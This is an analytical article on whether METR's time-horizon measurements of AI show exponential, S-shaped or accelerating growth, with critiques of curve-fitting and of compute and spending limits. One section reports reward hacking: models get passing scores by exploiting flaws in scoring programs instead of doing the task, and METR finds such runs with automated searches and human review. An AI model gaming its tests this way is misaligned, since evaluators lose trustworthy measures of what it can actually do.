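In the January suite, METR had timings from people who successfully completed the task for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Across the whole suite, by Nguyen and Fithian's count, only 29% of task lengths are expert estimates. The estimates are therefore concentrated among the long tasks, which determine the newest models' horizons.

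Suppose the estimated human times for long tasks are double what they should be. The newest horizons would then be half as long, while GPT-4's would stay the same, so the record would lose one doubling. From 2019 to the end of 2025 there were 12 or 13 doublings, and losing one would lengthen the doubling time by about 8%. From 2024 to the end of 2025 there were only about seven, and losing one would lengthen it by about a sixth. Errors in the human times therefore hardly matter for the long-run trend, but in METR's list, Tom Cunningham noted that they could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The times for the hardest tasks could instead be too short if METR gave those tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test. True growth would then be faster than the chart shows.

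The shortage of long tasks also makes the time horizons of the strongest models uncertain. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which is why its interval reaches 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein publicly stressed how noisy the figure was, and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. From May, METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

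The November suite was meant to raise this limit, and it should make the newest horizons less sensitive to a handful of tasks. But Newsroom America describes the added tasks as estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Adding long tasks reduces the random error in a horizon but doesn't correct any bias those time estimates share.

Cheating has produced the largest uncertainty. Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review and rescore where necessary.

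In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheated runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. None of these methods is obviously right, because a cheated run doesn't show whether the model can do the task.

The gap between 11 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, and it affects the slope because earlier models don't have the same gap. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3.6 hours some ten months before. If Sol's is 11 hours, the horizon doubled about every six months. If it is 71 hours, the doubling time was a little over two months, and at 270 hours, about a month and a half. One such model has less effect on a trend measured over a long series, but anyone who claims that the trend has recently sped up or slowed down should say how they counted the cheating.

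### Equal factors, unequal gains

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, so going from two-minute to four-minute tasks should be as big a step for a model as going from two-hour to four-hour tasks. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's public data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 models up to Claude Mythos Preview.

They replaced log₂ t in the formula with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The spline can rise steeply in one place and hardly at all in another, but it can't fall, and all 26 models share it. They also built a fuller version that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and accounts for similar results on related tasks and repeated runs.

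The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In that flat range, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) had argued on general grounds that equal steps on such charts needn't be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian show where in METR's data the gains are unequal.

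To check whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, they fitted each version to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both new versions were more accurate than a METR-style formula on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the correction hardly changes the starting level for current forecasts.

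It could matter more for growth rates that start in 2023 or 2024, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o both fall inside the flat stretch. A rough check is to use only models above it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Two models with wide confidence intervals can't establish a trend, but the recent pace doesn't seem to come from the flat stretch.

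Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential pattern. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates shared 99.6% of their variation with METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of growing ability than of time horizons in the strict sense.

Their result is more worrying for the future of the chart. The data they used stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If month-long tasks are barely harder for AI than week-long ones, horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability. If they are much harder, horizons could level off while models improve as fast as before. The November suite extends into this range, so its trend needs the same test.

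### Misreadings of an accurate chart

Some objections are about what people conclude from the chart, so they don't affect the level or the slope. Most of METR's January list is about these conclusions. The most common mistake is to think that a model with a 12-hour horizon works alone for 12 hours. The 12 hours is how long the task takes a human, and models usually finish much sooner.

A horizon for software also doesn't carry over to other work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Horizons in other fields have also grown roughly exponentially, so the main difference so far is in their length. But in some fields, human time may be a poor measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance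 programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should reflect the hours it takes, and a model's success, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a company can hand over all its tasks of up to 12 hours to AI. Some work isn't worth automating below 98% reliability, and people still have to write instructions and check results. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix. Measuring how much AI speeds up research requires studying how researchers spend their time with it, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to do at one company.

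METR's tasks may also make the models look more capable than they are. AI companies can train models on any task that a program can score, and they train heavily on such tasks. Kwa admits that it is hard for METR to write scorable tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own. The chart could therefore be right about METR's tasks while models improve more slowly at other work.

The time horizon becomes harder to interpret as it grows. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues and a manager who comments along the way, whereas METR's original tasks are self-contained and involve no interaction with people. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace someone who gets regular feedback, or that it can do the whole job alone. Kwa says neither interpretation is right when the horizon is measured on self-contained tasks like METR's.

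## Compare the exponential with its rivals on the same data

Even if METR's horizons were exact, they would not show which curve is right. Researchers and critics have drawn an S-curve that passed its midpoint in 2025, a pair of straight lines with a jump between them in 2024, and a curve that reaches infinity by 2030. All of them match past data well, and they differ mainly at dates for which nobody has data yet.

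### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Take an exponential and a logistic curve that start out the same. When the exponential stands at x, the logistic stands at x/(1 + x/K), where K is its ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 hours, they compare like this:

| Exponential | Logistic | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.99 hours | 1% |
| 10 hours | 9.1 hours | 9% |
| 30 hours | 23 hours | 23% |
| 100 hours | 50 hours | 50% |

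The logistic's percentage shortfall from the exponential always equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320, so its lower end was 47% below the estimate. A single measurement with that much uncertainty couldn't distinguish the two curves until the logistic reached 47 hours, almost its inflection point. Combining measurements of many models gives more precision. But anyone who fits an exponential to the same data will also choose a slightly longer doubling time, which hides part of the shortfall.

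More precise measurements wouldn't fully solve the problem, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain. They describe the growth of any S-curve as

growth per unit of time = k · H(y) · y

Here y is the current level, k is the initial growth rate, and H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In a logistic curve, H is 1 − y/K, where K is the ceiling, so the damping begins at once and increases in proportion to y. Real processes needn't slow down this way. Suppose H stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling. The curve is then exponential up to that point, and even infinitely many exact measurements below 50 hours would fit a ceiling of 100 hours and a ceiling of 100,000 hours equally well. When someone fits a logistic curve to early data, the ceiling they estimate therefore comes mostly from their choice of formula.

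Noise makes the ceiling harder to estimate, even when the process really is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy points from before the midpoint of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling from them, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. But they had allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, with all values equally likely beforehand, so a guess with no data would have averaged exactly 1. The closeness of these averages to the true ceiling is therefore little evidence that the method works.

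These fits also tend to err in the same direction, putting the inflection point close to the date of the analysis and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In 1956, M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and forecasters have been predicting an imminent peak ever since. A paper from July 2020 predicted a total of 14 million Covid-19 infections worldwide, and a year later there had been at least ten times as many. Sandberg and colleagues therefore advise treating an estimated ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think the damping was strong from the start.

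### An S-curve with its midpoint in 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) is the best-known attempt to fit an S-curve to METR's data. It uses 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had considered an S-curve in its original paper but set it aside because the inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues' fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

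They also tried a formula that splits a model's horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Reasoning" applies only to reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and "base" is what a model can do without reasoning. The two γs are weights. When both parts follow sigmoids, base capability passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues suggest that larger models and more data drove the early growt​h until they became too expensive, and that reasoning then took over. Without another breakthrough of that size, progress would level off.

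They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between each curve and METR's horizons. Its square root is the size of a typical miss, apparently in minutes.

| Curve | What they fitted it to | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizons | 27 | 5 |
| Base × reasoning, both sigmoids | Successes and failures on tasks | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 |
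| Base × reasoning, both splines | Successes and failures on tasks | 512 | 23 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | Successes and failures on tasks | 2,875 | 54 |

The single sigmoid fits best by a wide margin, but the table compares fitting methods as much as it compares curves. The product of exponentials in the last row includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, with γ₂ set to zero, so it could not have done worse if Ge and colleagues had fitted both to the horizons themselves. It did eight times worse because they fitted it to something else. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they scored every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

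Measuring the errors in raw minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the influence on the fit. A 10% miss on a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, which adds 324 to the total when squared. Overstating GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes by a factor of two adds only 16. GPT-2's horizon was a few seconds at most, so a curve could overstate it fiftyfold and barely change the total. In effect, the sigmoid's three adjustable numbers had to match only half a dozen recent models. Logarithms are the better choice here because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. The interval for Opus 4.5, for example, spans about a factor of two in each direction.

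The sigmoid's prediction can be checked, because a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. At the fitted inflection point, 6 June 2025, the curve should have been between o3's 94 minutes in April and GPT-5's 137 minutes in August, which puts the ceiling between about 3 and 4.5 hours. METR's January 2026 table had Opus 4.5 above that, at 320 minutes, but the list of 15 models stops just before Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, the month of the preprint, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours.

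The same models have longer horizons on METR's enlarged task suite, 121 minutes for o3 and 214 for GPT-5, so the corrected ceiling would be 4 to 7 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, overlaps with that range. The later figures of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and about a working week for GPT-6 Astra are far above it.

The two-part formula's forecast held up a little longer, because it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 before flattening. At one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about 7 hours by that date, or 11 on the newer suite. Mythos had passed both figures by April, so METR's original exponential was also too slow. In the nine months after its paper came out, METR (2026) measured a roughly sixfold rise in horizons, compared with the 2.4-fold rise that a seven-month doubling time gives.

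### What the theorem proves

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a product of k sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time. Before any sigmoid reaches its inflection point, the product grows exponentially, k times as fast as a single sigmoid. Each time a sigmoid passes its inflection point, the growth rate falls by one k-th of its original value. After the last one passes, the product is within a factor of four of its ceiling. With three sigmoids and an original doubling time of four months, the doubling time would lengthen to about six months, then to twelve, and then growth would nearly stop.

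This fits Kurzweil's picture of technologies taking over from one another. But the theorem takes the number of sigmoids as given, and it can't show that the last one has already arrived. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau is built in unless there are new breakthroughs, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge how likely a breakthrough is.

The theorem also describes a simpler process than the one they fitted. In its product of sigmoids, growth can only slow down, but METR's doubling time got shorter around the time reasoning models appeared. The fitted formula allows growth to speed up because reasoning enters it as 1 plus a bonus, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

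Another problem with dating the end of base progress to November 2024 is that nearly every model on the list after October 2024 is a reasoning model. For these models, the data contain only the product of base and reasoning, so a fast-growing base with slow-growing reasoning would look much the same as the reverse.

### Alexander's reply and the default forecast

In his essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives this paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". The runners-up are solar power forecasts, which year after year showed growth about to level out, and UN projections, which repeatedly showed falling birth rates about to stop falling. Alexander grants that every exponential ends, but denies that it has to end "at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". The paper made the error that Sandberg and colleagues had described, placing the inflection point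 near the present and the ceiling not far above the latest data.

The criticism is a little hard on Ge and colleagues, who say they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They even call continued exponential growth plausible. METR had reported that its exponential accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons, and Ge and colleagues are right that such a figure doesn't exclude other curves. But they also conclude that the increase "is not exponential", which is a much stronger claim. The version for the ICML machine learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, replaces the question in the original title with a statement. Its abstract repeats both the modest aim and the claim that the inflection point has passed. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate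 AI forecasts, and the single sigmoid did badly by that standard within weeks.

Alexander also proposes that people with no theory of what drives a trend use Lindy's Law as a default and expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, this gives AI progress a median of seven more years, with a 22% chance of ending within two years (2 / (7 + 2)).

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and by Epoch's account the trend in AI changed in late 2024, about 20 months before he wrote in May 2026. Under the rule, the chance of another change within two years is then 24/(20 + 24), or about 55%. That change could be either a slowdown or a further acceleration, and the rule does not distinguish between them.

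### Epoch's test on unseen data

Predicting new data is much harder for a curve than matching the data it was fitted to. In its April 2026 comparison, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to early data, used each to predict later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months. Epoch did this for ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML.

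The candidate curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch tried four ways of selecting and spacing the data points, and its main conclusions held with all four.

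On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Epoch's result is good evidence that progress sped up on the other measures, but it is little evidence for or against a ceiling. None of the eight curves had one, and six of them couldn't slow down at all. Epoch also used hindsight to separate reasoning models from the others. A forecaster in early 2024 couldn't have used a category that didn't exist yet, so the winning pair of lines had an advantage that real forecasters lack. On any single measure, several other accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch doesn't commit to a growth rate. It also can't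 tell which change was responsible, because companies began to use more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power per answer within the same few months.

### A step, a new slope or another S-curve

If reasoning had brought only a one-time jump, models would have improved at the old pace afterward. Epoch found both a jump and faster improvement afterward, so a jump alone can't explain the progress in mathematics and coding.

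A lasting new slope is much harder to tell apart from another S-curve in its steep stretch. Suppose older methods double the horizon every seven months, and reasoning adds doublings at the same rate, so that the combined doubling time is 3.5 months. Suppose also that reasoning can multiply the horizon by 32 in total before its gains run out. That is five doublings, which would take 35 months, from September 2024 to August 2027. Until then, the chart would look like a permanent new exponential. Afterwards, the doubling time would return to seven months. (A real S-curve would fade more gradually, but its early part would be just as hard to recognise.)

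Ge and colleagues expect a plateau instead of a return to the slower pace because, in their fit, the older methods have also stopped improving. What happens after the gains from reasoning level off therefore depends on whether larger models and more data still help, and whether another method arrives in time. ECI's straight line from September 2024 to September 2026 suggests that the gains from reasoning hadn't faded by then. But it doesn't help answer either question, since an S-curve in its steep stretch and a lasting new slope would both produce that line.

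### Growth that reaches infinity

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* relied partly on growth faster than exponential. Kokotajlo's team forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their two methods started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and extended the trend until the horizon was long enough, in their judgment, for a superhuman coder. They gave 45% weight to a superexponential version, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

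If the first doubling takes T, the total time for all the doublings is

T · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

The team's central estimate for T was 4.5 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The table leaves out any extra speed-up from AI helping with AI research, which they added separately.

| 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter | Time at a constant 4.5 months |
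|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | 18 months | 22.5 months |
| 256 hours, or six working weeks | 10 | 29 months | 45 months |
| About 130 working years | 20 | 40 months | 90 months |
| About 134,000 working years | 30 | 43 months | 135 months |

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal pointed out that the date the formula reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, not on the starting horizon. If AI could do only 15-nanosecond tasks in 2025, the formula would still reach infinity after 45 months. It would take the first 44 months to get from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes, and the last month to get from 15 minutes to infinity.

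AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues against changing the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, the doubling time depends on the current horizon, not the date. A world with 15-nanosecond AI would be about 36 doublings further back on the same curve, where one doubling takes around 16 years. This answers the nanosecond example well, but it doesn't justify the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

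If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%, the curve would reach infinity in 90 months instead of 45. Yet the original simulations used a fixed 10%, with no range of uncertainty. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later used his own coding experience to estimate how much easier doublings become. Comparing a step from one to four hours with a step from one to four weeks implied about 7% per doubling, and comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. The team chose a median of 8% for its next model, and Lifland describes his intuitions as weak evidence.

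The past data can't supply the figure. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 points, each with three adjustable numbers, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached infinity and the other reached a horizon of a few months. More recent data have the same problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. Starting from there, a constant doubling time of 3.6 months gives 32 hours after 18 months, and a doubling time that starts at 4.5 months and shrinks by 10% with each doubling gives 29 hours. METR couldn't tell these apart. After another 18 months, the constant doubling time gives about six working months and the shrinking one gives 20 working years.

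The case for superexponential growth therefore rests on two conceptual arguments. The first, which METR had already noted in its original paper, is that an AI able to do every task a human expert can, however long, has an infinite horizon by definition. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point. Lifland's other argument is that long projects all draw on the same skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that has learned these well enough for a one-year project may need little further improvement to complete a two-year one.

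titotal doubts both. A task that takes a person a year may need years of experience, and there are far fewer worked examples of such tasks for AI to learn from than of short ones. An infinite horizon also seems implausible to titotal, because even a thousand-year task would be within reach only of an extremely powerful system. The argument from definition survives this objection, since it requires only that AI match people at every length they can manage. But it doesn't show when the acceleration starts. The horizon could grow exponentially for many years and turn upward only shortly before AI matches people at everything. AI Futures Project concedes that this is conceivable, but still thinks the original model should have given superexponential growth more than 45%.

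After all corrections to the forecast, including those from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the median date for a superhuman coder in Lifland's version of the horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. titotal had found a bug in how the code calculated the speed-up from AI research help, and fixing that bug on its own delayed the median by nine months. The team paid each critic $500.

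The team's other method also had the problem of an unknown ceiling. It began with a logistic curve for scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which the team put the best human's score at 1.5. When titotal used a computer to fit the ceiling, it came out barely above the scores that AI had already reached. The team had assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and reported that anything from 1.75 to 2.25 gave similar dates. But all of those ceilings are above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would have predicted that AI would never match the best human.

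### How to compare curves honestly

Some of these disputes will be settled by new models within a year and others won't. Suppose Astra's horizon in September 2026 was 40 hours and the underlying doubling time is 3.6 months. The curves then give these values for the best model a year later:

| Curve | 50% horizon in September 2027 |
|---|---|
| Logistic with a ceiling of 100 hours | 87 hours |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | About 300 hours |
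| Exponential | About 400 hours |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | About 580 hours |

If the measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, only the 100-hour ceiling would stand out. A person who claims in 2027 that one of the other three has won will need better evidence than a single new model. The following steps help to judge any such claim:

1. Use the same models, task suite and cut-off date for every curve, and include every frontier model that had a published score by that date.
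2. Fit and score all the curves with the same measure of error. For time horizons, compare logarithms.
3. Hide the newest data, fit the curves to the rest and see which predicts best. Repeat this from several starting dates, and don't let any curve use categories that people invented later.
4. Include at least one curve that levels off and one that accelerates. Count the adjustable numbers in each, since a curve with more of them can fit the past better and still predict worse.
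5. Ask for the full range of ceilings or infinity dates that fit nearly as well as the best one. Modis suggests refitting with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling.
6. Refit the S-curve as if it were six months ago, then a year ago. If the inflection point moves along with the date of the analysis, it comes from the method and not from AI.
7. Check whether the ruler bent. The doubts that Nguyen and Fithian raise about longer tasks apply to any sudden bend in the horizon.
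8. Ask what would cause the predicted bend and when. A ceiling needs something that runs short, such as money, chips or data, and an acceleration needs something that makes each improvement easier than the last.

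## Ask whether money and computing power can keep growing

A trend lasts only as long as its causes do. AI has progressed mainly because companies have spent more and more money to increase compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model. They have also found algorithms that get the same result with less compute, expanded reinforcement learning, and let models calculate for longer before answering. Each of these has its own limit.

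### Current growth rates

| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Cost of that training | 3.5× | Recent trend |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | Since 2023 |
| Length of a training run | 1.4× | Since 2020 |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| OpenAI's total compute | About 4× | 2023 to 2025 |
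| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3.5× | Rough estimate |

Most of these rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Spending grows 3.5× a year and chips improve 1.49× a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2×, which matches the growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from higher spending. If spending kept growing at this rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion today to $43 billion in three years.

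Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for the growth of training compute, but has little data on closed models since early 2025. The growth of algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) put it at 3.5× a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a far higher figure for catching up with existing models, but its data exclude proprietary models whose compute is unknown.

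### What more compute buys

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues measured how a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as compute grows:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Using ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told 80,000 Hours that this was "a pretty bad scaling relationship". If compute grows 5× a year, a millionfold increase takes between eight and nine years.

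A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in what a model can do. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training methods barely differ from one size to the next. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line, so multiplying compute by a given factor multiplied the horizon by a roughly constant factor. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks.

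The line levelled off slightly for the largest models. One likely reason is that all the Llama models trained on the same text, and larger models need more text to make good use of their size. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, the figure rose to 95%. They don't consider the test decisive because it covers only two model families and they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

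Companies now use their compute differently than in 2020. Kaplan's law describes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Transformer, a news site, reports that each GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last until GPT-5, which used less pre-training compute than its predecessor. Companies instead increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning and for inference, the calculation a model does when it answers. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for human-written text, because a model can practise on tasks whose results a program can check. But Ord estimates that it gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training does.

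### A slowdown worked through

Suppose the horizon doubles every four months while compute grows 5× a year, and compute growth then falls to 2× a year. Compute would go from doubling about 2.3 times a year to doubling once. If progress depended on compute alone, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen by the same factor, from four months to about nine.

Better algorithms soften the blow if they keep arriving at the same pace. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would slow from 17.5× a year (5 × 3.5) to 7× (2 × 3.5), and the doubling time would lengthen only to about six months. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues describe this with a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate:

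dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute growth halves, algorithmic progress and growth in the horizon halve too.

| After compute growth falls from 5× to 2× a year | Doubling time | Growth of the horizon in three years |
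|---|---|---|
| Algorithms keep improving at 3.5× a year | 5.9 months | About 70× |
| Half of algorithmic progress slows with compute | 7.2 months | About 32× |
| All of it slows with compute | 9.3 months | About 15× |
| For comparison: compute growth doesn't slow | 4 months | 512× |

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, the slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to come after the slowdown begins.

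Those dates assume the old seven-month doubling time. At METR's latest pace, the best AI system would reach a one-month horizon in 2027, before the projected slowdown could delay it. The model also doesn't explain why horizons started doubling much faster around 2024. Training compute has grown at about the same rate since 2020, so something else must have changed. And the model leaves out the possibility that AI systems do the research themselves.

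### How far spending can rise

The leading AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the world does for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the total supply.

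To keep quadrupling at that point, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would have to exceed $8 trillion in 2030. One trillion is already almost 1% of what the world produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

A slowdown in spending wouldn't stop progress, though. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* assumes that investment stops rising as a share of the economy while algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.4×. Effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years. It now grows 15× a year (5× from computing power and 3× from algorithms), so the slowdown would stretch a four-month doubling time to about seven and a half months, provided algorithmic progress doesn't slow too.

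Revenue growth has so far supported the optimists. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026. Much of the rise came from Anthropic, and Todd notes that its growth may slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

Investment is harder to sustain. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. To spend more than that cash flow, they have to use savings, borrow or find outside investors. Those investors expect steady progress, so a technical slowdown could also cut off the money. In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore reports that AI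 pioneer Yoshua Bengio warned that progress could hit a wall and a financial crash could follow, though Bengio called a stall unlikely.

### Chips, power and building time

The computing power of newly sold chips grew about 6× in 2023 but has grown only 2.5× a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips go on sale. According to Todd, the price of renting chips rose by 30% in four months in early 2026, after historically falling by about 30% a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than supply.

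Processors also need fast memory, so a shortage of memory chips would limit AI chip production. Memory supply grew quickly up to March 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, the rate at which they can move data, grew 4.1× a year.

Power and construction take longer to expand. xAI built its first Colossus data centre, which needs about 300 megawatts, in 122 days, but a site that needs more than a gigawatt usually takes years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* therefore predicted that compute growth would slow, and put Meta's Hyperion site at late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest site by January 2028. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so longer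 building times haven't yet slowed the largest projects.

The length of training runs has a nearer limit. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because newer chips and methods overtake them. On current trends, it expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

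### Ord's case for slowing from 2027

Ord argues that much of the recent progress came from a cheap increase in reinforcement learning that companies can't repeat. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he compares two charts of mathematics competition scores that OpenAI published with o1. Using a hundred times more compute for inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using a hundred times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute.

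The early increases were still cheap because companies had been spending almost nothing on reinforcement learning. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were close.

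He also finds that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make use of longer answers. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the model Ord assumes Anthropic built it from. On hard mathematics problems, the newer model scored 34 points higher, but only 6 of those points remained when he compared answers of the same length. The other 28 came from answers up to 30 times as long. Across three benchmarks, longer answers accounted for 63% to 92% of the gain. Companies have to pay for the extra length every time the model gives a long answer, whereas training is a one-time expense.

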